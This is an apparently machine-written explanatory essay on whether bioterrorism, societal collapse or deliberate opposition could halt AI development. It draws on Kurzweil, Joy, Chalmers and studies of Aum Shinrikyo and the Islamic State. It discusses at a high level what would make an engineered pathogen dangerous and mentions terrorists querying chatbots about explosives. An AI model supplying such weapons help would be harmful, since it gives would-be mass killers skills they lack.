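# Terrorist misuse of advanced technology, societal collapse and the halting of AI development

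## The argument and its terms

Derailment of artificial intelligence (AI) development means that an outside event or decision delays advanced AI past its forecast date or prevents it entirely. Forecasters usually work from trends in computing or surveys of researchers. Both methods assume that laboratories, chip factories and power grids will keep running, and that people will keep wanting what they produce.

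Either assumption could fail. Terrorists with access to an advanced technology, such as the means to engineer a pathogen, could do so much damage that the societies doing AI research collapse. People who object to AI could also stop the research through violence, protest or law. Technology enthusiasts share some of this worry. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist who popularised the idea of a coming "singularity", has warned about bioterrorism.

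Philosophers, forecasters and catastrophic risk researchers have each written about parts of the problem, but they use terms differently. For example, one common threshold for a "global catastrophe" is roughly eighty times as high as another. A probability means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to, so this section defines the terms first.

### Transformative AI and the singularity

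"Transformative AI" is a term from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a great deal to judgement and added a more detailed version with three tests, any one of which is enough:

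- AI systems could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, for about what human workers cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

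None of the tests requires consciousness or all-round ability. A system that could only read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments would pass if it sped up science enough. The term is therefore looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and much looser than "superintelligence", an intellect far beyond that of humans in virtually every domain. Because the tests are easier to meet, a system is likely to meet them sooner, which leaves fewer years in which derailment could happen first.

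In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition confused it with the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences and think-tank reports, which usually refers to a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death and the two world wars.

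Even so, the definition is hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several versions of it, points out that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. People could live through the arrival of transformative AI and disagree for years about whether it had happened. A complete halt in AI research would be easier to recognise, though a slowdown with several causes might not be.

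"Singularity" is an older term, with less agreement about its meaning. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) traces the word to a 1983 opinion article by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and its wider fame to Vinge's 1993 essay and Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In the loosest sense Chalmers describes, the word covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strictest, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers prefers a middle sense, taken from the statistician I. J. Good, in which a machine better than humans at designing machines designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. *The Singularity: A Reply*, also by Chalmers, describes this as a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations of self-designed systems.

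Kurzweil uses the term "singularity" fairly loosely. He defines it as the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, and he dates it to 2045. He bases this on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that the power of information technologies grows exponentially and that wars and recessions barely disturb the trend. Anyone who thinks terrorism could derail AI has to reject at least the second part of this claim.

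Thorstad (2024) argues against the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers. Even if he is right, the question of derailment remains, because none of Karnofsky's three tests requires an explosion. AI that took over most paid work at a steady pace would still be transformative, and an attack or a ban could prevent it.

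### Four speed bumps

In 2012, before he wrote for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which lists four "speed bumps" on the path to AI:

1. An end to Moore's law, the long-running pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.
2. Depletion of easy discoveries, so that each further advance takes more research effort than the one before.
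3. Societal collapse.
4. Disinclination, meaning that people choose not to build advanced AI or prevent others from building it.

This report concerns societal collapse and disinclination. Chip scaling and the difficulty of research are features of the technology itself, and forecasters can track both using data such as the cost of a unit of computing or the number of researchers an advance requires. They cannot foresee a war or a moratorium from those data alone.

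Chalmers built the same reservation into his argument. Its three premises are that there will be AI of at least human level before long, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. Each premise includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. If the definition covered everything that could prevent a singularity, the argument would amount only to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. If the human brain turned out to be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, the argument would fail, but that limit would not be a defeater, because the capacity to create much more intelligent systems would never have existed.

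He divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are a lack of will to build AI, or opposition that prevents others from building it. He thinks that the study of AI alone cannot rule out either kind, and that motivational defeaters are more likely.

The division fits the last two speed bumps fairly well, but anti-technology extremism is harder to place. The term covers support for or use of violence motivated by hostility to technology, and excludes lawful criticism and protest. A group that burns down a data centre, for example, acts out of opposition to AI, but it does so by damaging the circumstances in which other people build it. Such extremism belongs with disinclination, because the aim is to stop the technology. A terrorist who releases a pathogen, by contrast, may have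 no opinion about AI, and if AI research ends as a result, that is a side effect.

### Collapse and catastrophe

Societal collapse is a large and lasting loss of the institutions, industry and trade on which a complex society depends. It can be regional or global, which matters for AI because other regions could continue developing it after a regional collapse. The definition doesn't depend on the number of deaths. A society could lose its electricity grid and currency with relatively few deaths at first, or lose a tenth of its people and keep its institutions.

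Writers usually measure a global catastrophe in deaths, but they disagree widely about how many it takes. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) concedes that the field has no single precise definition. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a standard volume, propose a low threshold on a website of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. They count an event that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, even if some region escapes unharmed, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of loss. Their example of a qualifying event is an influenza pandemic.

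The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held between June and October 2022, set a far higher threshold for a catastrophe. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the event had to kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, or around 800 million people today. Perhaps nothing in recorded history meets that standard. The Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about a fifth of the world's population, by the same account, but over decades. The tournament defined "extinction" as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

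Forecasters gave very different probabilities for catastrophe and extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Dividing one median by the other is crude, but it suggests that experts thought about three catastrophes in ten would end in extinction, and superforecasters about one in nine, so both groups expected humanity to survive most catastrophes. The figures do not directly measure the risk of derailment. They leave out collapse, which may fall between catastrophe and extinction or may not fit on the same scale, and they include disasters that AI itself might cause.

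An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Societal collapse can qualify under the second part of this definition. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of rival definitions, gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, after which advanced technological civilisation never returns. Most analysts of existential risk want to count this as an existential catastrophe, even though it is not extinction.

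Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She points out that, on this definition, an observer can never be certain at the time that one has occurred. Her example is a world dictatorship that looks permanent but might fall. Similarly, people living in the ruins thirty years after a collapse could not know whether their descendants would rebuild. The alternative is to define the catastrophe by the loss of expected value, so that a collapse with poor prospects of recovery could qualify whatever happened afterwards.

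### Two chains of events

The route through terrorism is a chain of five events, and each has to follow from the one before.

1. Somebody attempts an attack with an advanced technology.
2. The attack causes mass harm. The pathogen may fail to spread, or the police may arrive first.
3. The harm brings down institutions, industry and trade across much of the world. Governments and markets may hold even when many people have died.
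4. AI work halts. The collapse may spare the countries where the laboratories and chip factories are.
5. Nobody takes the work up again. Survivors may rebuild, and they would know from surviving records that the technology was possible.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. If every step after the first had an even chance, one attempt in sixteen would end AI research for good, and even odds seem too high for several of these steps. But attackers can try more than once, so repeated failure at the second step does not rule out later success. The steps also depend on one another. An attack severe enough to bring down many states at once would probably damage industry more and slow recovery, so it would be wrong to multiply by the average chance of recovery from past disasters.

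Opposition is in principle a more direct way to halt AI than societal collapse, since it targets AI itself. Opponents must first stop work somewhere, by frightening researchers, wrecking equipment, or persuading a legislature. The stop must then become worldwide, because a project abandoned in one country can continue in another. It must also last through changes of government and every later generation that might want the technology. Chalmers grants that people might prevent AI by legal, financial or military means, but doubts that they could do so indefinitely. Violence seems least able to make the stop worldwide, because there are too many targets in too many countries. A treaty could cover the world, but it might not last, because signatories can withdraw.

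The first route can also lead into the second. An attack that killed many people without causing society to collapse might still turn governments against AI, particularly if the attackers had used it.

### Delay, permanent halt and the date

Derailment can mean either a delay or a permanent halt, and an argument that establishes one may not support the other. A collapse followed by eighty years of rebuilding would falsify a forecast of transformative AI by 2045, but not Chalmers's first premise, because by "before long" he means within centuries.

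The difference is larger still for anyone who measures outcomes by total well-being over the whole future. *Existential risk*, a page on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, reproduces Bostrom's calculation that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that calculation, a century lost to rebuilding is trivial, while a halt that deprived humanity of most of its potential would be among the worst possible outcomes. This conclusion depends on a utilitarian view that many people reject, and on whether humanity would lose that much of its potential without advanced AI.

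The date when transformative AI arrives matters because risk accumulates. A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring within ten years and nearly 10 per cent within a hundred. The sooner transformative AI arrives, the less time there is for attacks, wars and changes of political mood to happen first. In 2016 Karnofsky gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, and over half of that period has now passed. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. If the later date is right, several more generations of potential terrorists and legislators will have time to act before it arrives.

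However, a short wait is not necessarily safe. The simple sum holds only if the yearly risk stays constant, and progress towards AI could raise that risk by giving attackers better tools and opponents something definite to oppose. Chalmers allowed for the second possibility when he wrote that most humans might lose the inclination to build such machines as the event drew near.

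## Kurzweil's warning about terrorists and his case against giving technology up

Ray Kurzweil has warned since 1999 that terrorists could use biotechnology to kill people on an enormous scale. He proposes building defences faster. He has argued for almost as long against relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a line of research because it is too dangerous. These views bear on whether terrorists could derail AI development and whether people could choose to stop it.

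### The engineered virus

In a 2005 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, Kurzweil said he had recognised the danger while writing his first book in the 1980s but left it out because it was not yet public knowledge. He did not want to turn on the television after a disaster and hear that the idea had come from him. By the time he wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), it was publicly known, so he included it.

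He described the virus most fully in a lecture of July 2005, published as *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (2006). It would be deadly, spread easily through the air, and be stealthy, with an incubation period long enough for carriers to infect others before anyone noticed an outbreak. New natural viruses appear from time to time, but they are not at the worst end of the range on all three counts. SARS, for example, killed about 30 per cent of patients by Kurzweil's figure (the usual estimate is nearer 10) and spread fairly easily, but its incubation period was short. A bioterrorist could try to combine all three properties.

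Kurzweil thinks this threat is worse than nuclear terrorism because the means are more widespread. An atomic bomb requires scarce materials and specialised knowledge, but he says a routine college laboratory has everything needed to engineer a pathogen. He told the Council that anyone could send a genome to a mail-order company and have it made. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calls such a virus an existential threat that is "already here", since a bioterrorist could use the same technology that researchers use against cancer and heart disease.

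His timing changed over these years. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), a reply to the computer scientist Bill Joy, he wrote that the means would "soon" exist. His *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (February 2004) said they already existed, and in the 2005 lecture he said that someone could release an existential-threat pathogen "right now". More than twenty years later, nobody has. This suggests that the task is harder than he implied, though it doesn't refute him, because few people would want to do it. In the same lecture he thought a catastrophic accident unlikely because any of these dangers would take "very exquisite engineering", but a terrorist in a college laboratory would need to do that engineering too.

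By 2024 Kurzweil's emphasis had shifted. *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), a TIME essay adapted from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is mainly about autonomous weapons and the alignment of advanced AI with human wellbeing, and does not mention bioterrorism. He hopes that humanity will use biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI responsibly, as it has so far refrained from nuclear war. The comparison is weak for terrorists, because nuclear weapons are controlled by a handful of governments that can each expect retaliation, whereas his earlier warning was about people whom nobody could deter in that way. He also wants the powers of AI to be broadly distributed, although he had earlier worried about the wide distribution of biotechnology. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, The New Republic's review of the book, found him even more confident of the singularity than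 in 2005.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist when he met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication, and it alarmed him. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long article for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics are more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy thought that the newer technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. Their products could also copy themselves, so one virus or machine could become many,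 while a bomb explodes only once.

Joy considered other responses first. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the same problems with them. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a defensive shield for the biosphere, a kind of immune system made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He also thought shields against genetic engineering would come too late and have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. He did little to demonstrate this, and much of his disagreement with Kurzweil depends on it.

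That left relinquishment, which for Joy meant limiting the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. American officials had realised that such weapons take great effort to create but are easy for rogue nations or terrorists to copy. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993 respectively. Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police because they have no clear division between military and commercial uses. Inspectors would have to look inside private companies on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

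The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. The convention also banned only weapons, while research in microbiology continued, so it supports a narrower kind of relinquishment than Joy's article seems to call for.

### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil accepts most of Joy's premises but rejects his remedy. He says that in debates he usually ends up defending Joy against scientists who think self-replicating technology is a century away.

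His first objection is that the same technologies are both dangerous and beneficial. Giving up biotechnology would mean telling millions of cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled. He sees nanotechnology as the end result of a trend towards miniaturisation in thousands of unrelated projects, so a government couldn't close it down as a single field. This shows that broad relinquishment would sacrifice great benefits, but not that every part of a technology depends on every other part. Kurzweil himself believes that engineers can forgo some applications and keep the rest.

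He also argues that a ban would drive research underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation. Responsible scientists would lose access to the knowledge they need for defence, and terrorists would have a "monopoly on deadly expertise". But in the same 2000 article he approvingly quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wrote that advanced medicine needs expensive equipment that only a rich, technologically progressive society can provide. If that is true, underground laboratories should fall behind as well. His objection to a ban is weaker for technologies that nobody has yet developed, such as transformative AI, than for dangerous knowledge that already exists, which terrorists can use without advancing the field.

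In *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*, his contribution to a panel with Joy and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, Kurzweil (2001) also said that enforcing a general halt would take a totalitarian government like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which would use technology to ban further technology. Joy had already conceded a loss of privacy and freedom. Kurzweil's own programme would bring some of the same loss, since it includes computer-assisted surveillance by the police. The two men differ over how much intrusion the danger justifies, and a ban on a few conspicuous activities would require far less intrusion than a ban on all progress.

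### Whether defences can keep pace

Kurzweil's most important reply is that defence can keep up with attack if governments pay for it. His favourite evidence is the computer virus. When the first ones appeared, observers predicted that more sophisticated versions would destroy computer networks. The viruses did become more sophisticated, but programmers learned to respond within hours or days, and in 2000 he estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. Biological viruses are deadlier, but he thinks this strengthens his case, because people will work harder against a lethal threat than against a nuisance.

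The analogy has some large gaps. Kurzweil credits the success in software partly to the absence of regulation, since nobody certifies programmers or their products. New medicines in the United States need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and he notes that bioterrorists face no such requirement. A software patch also reaches millions of machines at almost no cost, and the owner of an infected computer can erase it and start again. A drug has to be manufactured, and it cannot help people who have already died.

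Kurzweil did make definite proposals. At the 2001 panel, two months after the attacks of 11 September, he called for a defensive research programme with a budget equal to those of the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, which fund much of American science and medical research. For every dollar spent on new technologies, he wanted another spent on protection against their misuse. By 2005 he had testified to Congress in favour of a rapid-response system, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, that would work in three steps:

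1. Scientists sequence the genome of the new virus, which he thought would take a few days.
2. They design a drug based on RNA interference, a technique that uses small fragments of RNA to block particular genes, including those of a virus.
3. Manufacturers rapidly increase production of the drug.

Kurzweil said existing technology was good enough and nobody was organising the work. President George W. Bush's $7 billion programme adopted parts of his proposal, but Kurzweil thought it should have been ten times larger.

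A stealthy virus is the hardest case for this system, because nobody can begin sequencing until doctors notice a new disease, and a long incubation period delays that. Sequencing is also much quicker than producing a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes covid-19 in January 2020, within weeks of the first reported cases, but the first vaccines to pass large trials did not reach the public until December, after more than a million people had died. Kurzweil had asked for faster vaccine development and for production methods that do not rely on eggs, and that advice turned out better than his advice about RNA interference. Still, an eleven-month delay would do far more harm with the virus he describes.

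In the longer run, Kurzweil relies on technologies that did not exist when he wrote. He expected nanotechnology to provide a complete defence against biological viruses, human-level AI to provide one against rogue nanotechnology, and a still more intelligent AI to deal with a hostile AI. In 2005 he predicted that nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s. The blood-cell-sized robots he had in mind are not yet used for defence in 2026, so defenders have faced attackers with biotechnology, without nanotechnology to protect them, for longer than he expected.

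AI, the last defence in the series, is also the least secure. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, complained that the book describes dangerous scenarios for genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail but neglects those for AI. Kurzweil argues in the book that AI will reflect human values "because it will be us". Hibbard asked which of us it would be, and predicted that unregulated AI would serve the wealthy and powerful first. He pointed out that nuclear weapons are also in "our" hands, yet nobody takes this as a reason to leave them to the free market. He wanted AI to be regulated, and designed so that it would not want to evade regulation.

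Hibbard is right about the remedies, though Kurzweil was aware of the danger. In his 2005 lecture, Kurzweil called unfriendly AI the most daunting challenge of all and admitted that people can do little against a more intelligent system bent on destroying them. His best suggestion was an open and democratic society that passes its values on to its machines, which he granted was not foolproof. The lack of a foolproof remedy also matters for derailment. If Kurzweil is right that defenders will eventually need AI, a halt to AI research would leave them without it while the viruses remained, but AI may itself be a worse danger than the ones it is supposed to remove if Hibbard is right.

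### Broad and fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil describes his dispute with Joy as one about "granularity". He supports fine-grained relinquishment, which gives up particular applications within a field, rather than broad relinquishment, which gives up whole fields such as nanotechnology. His main example is a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists not build anything able to replicate itself in the natural environment. He also likes the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. A machine built this way has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server can stop it from multiplying.

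Neither idea offers much protection against an engineered virus. A virus carries its own genetic code, and Kurzweil concedes that the broadcast architecture is impossible in the biological world. He thinks biologists have done reasonably well with the guidelines they drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975, but he does not expect terrorists to follow them. Fine-grained relinquishment is therefore weakest in biotechnology, the one field where he says an existential threat already exists.

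Scientists can still withhold information. Hibbard reports that in October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy wrote a New York Times article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's argument the year before that society had largely controlled computer viruses because the necessary knowledge was widely available, and that restricting it would probably have favoured the attackers. He could reply that a complete genome helps attackers more than defenders, while knowledge of software viruses helps defenders more. That may well be so, but it means judging each case on its own facts, since a general rule that restrictions backfire would have supported publishing the genome.

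### Opponents as stones in a stream

Kurzweil takes the arguments of technology's opponents seriously but thinks the opponents are unlikely to succeed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* includes a long passage from Kaczynski's manifesto about human dependence on machines, and readers learn who wrote it only after turning the page. Joy found it the most troubling passage in the book. In 2000 Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that technology's benefits and risks are deeply entangled but disagreed about the balance between them. He considered giving up technology completely neither desirable nor feasible.

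Kurzweil expects more ordinary opposition to fail as well. Discussing objections from religious and political leaders in the 2005 questions and answers, he says that people objected to the plough too, and others used it anyway. He thinks the singularity will arrive through many small, apparently harmless steps, so no single step will provoke a general refusal. In his view, government opposition to stem cell research had not slowed cell therapy much and, if anything, had encouraged scientists to look for other methods, such as turning skin cells directly into heart cells. He compares such objections to stones in a stream, with progress flowing around them.

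The stem cell case is less reassuring for AI than Kurzweil suggests. Opponents of that research objected to destroying embryos and mostly had nothing against new treatments, so a different method could satisfy them, but someone who objects to machines more intelligent than humans will not be satisfied by a different way of building them. By 2024 Kurzweil was giving governments more credit, and he welcomed the European Union's AI Act and other official measures as encouraging signs. He still thought it very difficult to restrict any fundamental AI capability usefully, partly because the idea behind general intelligence is so broad. He also observed that the major military powers had declined to back a campaign against autonomous weapons, though China gave a qualified endorsement.

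Much of Kurzweil's case also concerns whether a ban would be wise, which doesn't settle whether one would happen and derail AI development. The loss of cancer treatments is a good reason not to ban biotechnology, but legislatures sometimes act against good reasons. Even a ban that let some research continue in secret might delay transformative AI by decades.

### A trend without a collapse

Kurzweil is confident that progress will continue because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. His longest series for computing begins with the punch-card machines of the 1890 American census and continues through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, took three years to double in 1900, two in the middle of the century and one by 2005. Asked whether war or intolerance could prevent the singularity, he answers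 that fifty million people died in the Second World War and that the problems of the century "had no effect" on the law. In his lecture he said they had, if anything, accelerated progress.

This is difficult to reconcile with the warning. If an engineered virus is an existential threat, at least one kind of event could disturb the trend, and the data contain no example of it. The war's fifty million deaths were about 2 per cent of the world's population at the time, far short of the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. American laboratories also kept working through the war, at a distance from most of the fighting. The record is reasonable evidence that computing can survive a war of that kind, but weak evidence about a collapse that reaches every country doing the research, which might leave nobody to record the trend.

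Kurzweil explains the smoothness of his curves with an analogy to gases. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the gas as a whole is highly predictable because the random motions average out. Similarly, one company's bankruptcy hardly matters when others are succeeding. But this averaging works only when the disturbances are largely independent. A pandemic would affect laboratories, suppliers and customers everywhere at once, so averaging over more of them would not remove the shock.

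The historian Michael Bess criticizes Kurzweil's extrapolation in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix to one of his books. Kurzweil says that the twentieth century achieved as much progress as twenty years would at the rate of 2000, and that the same amount would next take fourteen years, and then seven. Bess continues the halving and finds that after fifteen cycles, or about 27 years, a twentieth century's worth of change would fit into roughly eight hours, which he considers absurd.

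The calculation is not quite fair to Kurzweil, who says that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that assumption, the amount of progress after *t* years, measured in years at the rate of 2000, is about 14.4 × (2^(*t*/10) − 1). The first twenty years' worth takes about 12.5 years, the second 6.6, the third 4.5 and the fourth 3.4. The intervals shrink but do not keep halving, so progress does not speed up to a century's worth in eight hours after 27 years. The formula gives nearly 15,000 years of progress over the whole century, close to Kurzweil's own figure of 20,000. Bess therefore refutes a different claim from the one Kurzweil makes, though Kurzweil's is still extraordinary.

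Bess makes a better argument with his example of a nuclear chain reaction. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, and the number of splitting atoms doubles repeatedly within microseconds. The process stops when the fuel runs out or when the energy released blows the fuel apart. Kurzweil has an answer to the first kind of ending. When engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, they turned to transistors, and he expects a new method to replace each exhausted one. But developing new methods requires engineers, funds and factories, which the second kind of ending could destroy. Bioterrorism would be an ending of the second kind, because technical progress would give someone the means to wreck the society that produces it. The example cannot show when such an ending would come, and it might be well after 2045.

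Bess also recalls how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war in October 1962. Kurzweil's curve for computing runs smoothly through that year, but it would have looked the same up to that point if the crisis had ended in war, so its smoothness is poor evidence about how much danger there was.

Kurzweil could reconcile his two positions by making the law conditional, as Chalmers did with his phrase "absent defeaters". He would then have to lower the probability of any date for the singularity to allow for a catastrophe. If a collapse had a one-in-five chance of stopping the work before 2045, the forecast could be at most 80 per cent likely to come true. Joy reports that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". That estimate can't be used directly for this adjustment, because it covers the dangers of AI as well as those of biotechnology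 and nanotechnology, and a catastrophe caused by transformative AI would not have prevented its arrival. Joy gives no separate figure from Kurzweil for terrorism.

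## How terrorists adopt new technology and what AI adds

Kurzweil's warning about an engineered virus was mainly about capability. He argued that the knowledge and equipment were spreading, but said much less about who would want to use them. Security analysts usually divide a threat into intent (the wish to do a particular kind of harm), capability (the skill, money and equipment to do it) and opportunity (the chance to act before somebody intervenes). An attack that could bring down a society requires one group to have all three at the same time.

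A few people have wanted to kill on a massive scale, and many thousands of biologists have some of the relevant skills, but hardly anyone seems to have had both. AI could change this by giving people who already want to commit mass killing the skills they lack. The group that came closest to having everything it needed was active long before chatbots existed.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect founded in the 1980s by Shoko Asahara, who preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. By the early 1990s it had around ten thousand members in Japan, more in Russia, and assets that most estimates put at hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited young science and engineering graduates and built laboratories for them. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) describes the sect as seeking biological weapons expressly to cause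 human extinction. That may overstate its aim, since Asahara taught that his followers would survive the apocalypse, but very few groups have wanted anything close to extinction. The Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion, so the sect worked for years with little interference.

Its biological programme still failed. The sect tried several times to spread disease but apparently killed nobody. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, notes that this failure has attracted far less attention than the sect's chemical attacks, presumably in part because so little information was available. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) drew on interviews with members of the sect, some of them on death row.

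When the first edition of that study came out, Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, explained why chemistry had gone better than biology. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Researchers call this hands-on skill tacit knowledge. People acquire it by practice, usually beside someone who already has it, and find it hard to write down.

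The chemical programme did produce a weapon. On 20 March 1995, members of the sect released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, written a few years later, puts the toll at thirteen deaths and more than 5,500 injuries. A fourteenth victim died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability. An earlier sarin attack, in Matsumoto in 1994, killed eight people. Despite its money and staff, the sect killed about as many people with sarin as a single large car bomb can.

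Lack of practical skill was only one of several problems that more money would not have solved. Secrecy prevented the sect's scientists from consulting outside experts, who might have noticed their mistakes. Asahara's authority got the projects funded quickly, but it also made his subordinates reluctant to tell him when something did not work. By March 1995 the sect was expecting a police raid, so it made the sarin for the Tokyo attack in a hurry, and the sarin was impure.

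Aum is only one case, and another group might recruit somebody with the skills it lacked. Still, the record since 1995 has been less alarming than many people expected. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. None came in the roughly 25 years the review covers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The only one that caused any deaths was a series of contaminated letters posted in the United States in 2001, which killed five people. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review of biosecurity threats, counts 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019. Both totals average one a year or fewer.

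### Why most groups keep to guns and bombs

Hardly any group has tried to repeat Aum's experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian attribute this to the consequences of failure. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group that built it. Long experiments also give police and informers more time to discover them. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and they reliably produce the fear and publicity terrorists want.

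Most groups also have reasons not to want a pandemic. Even the Islamic State, which has been willing to kill large numbers of civilians, has supporters it would not want to infect. Byman and Subrahmanian are more worried about cults and nihilistic individuals who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose. The Federal Bureau of Investigation now has a category for some of them, "nihilistic violent extremists". These people seldom have an organisation behind them, and most couldn't pay for a weapons programme. Aum was unusual because it combined an apocalyptic creed with a large income.

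Terrorists do adopt some new weapons, despite their caution. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a 2026 study of the Islamic State by Broekaert and Clarke, draws on the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent groups tend to take up technologies that are cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and available in shops. Small drones meet all these conditions. The Islamic State first used them to film propaganda and later to drop explosives. According to Broekaert and Clarke, groups typically start with clumsy experiments and gradually refine their methods until effective use rises sharply, after which governments work out countermeasures.

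The Islamic State's vehicle bombs show how much refining a weapon depends on particular people. The group improved the bombs by trial and error, but their quality fell towards the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. Written instructions would have survived their deaths, so the group must have lost expertise that its manuals did not contain. A biological programme would probably be even more fragile, since it would rely on fewer specialists and take longer to recover from losing one.

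The Islamic State's use of AI has so far been amateurish. Its supporters began making propaganda images with AI around 2023. In June 2025, a magazine published by its branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan called using AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew the claim as an error. The magazine's practical suggestions included asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke found users on the group's own chat server asking chatbots about explosives, but could not tell whether the answers were useful.

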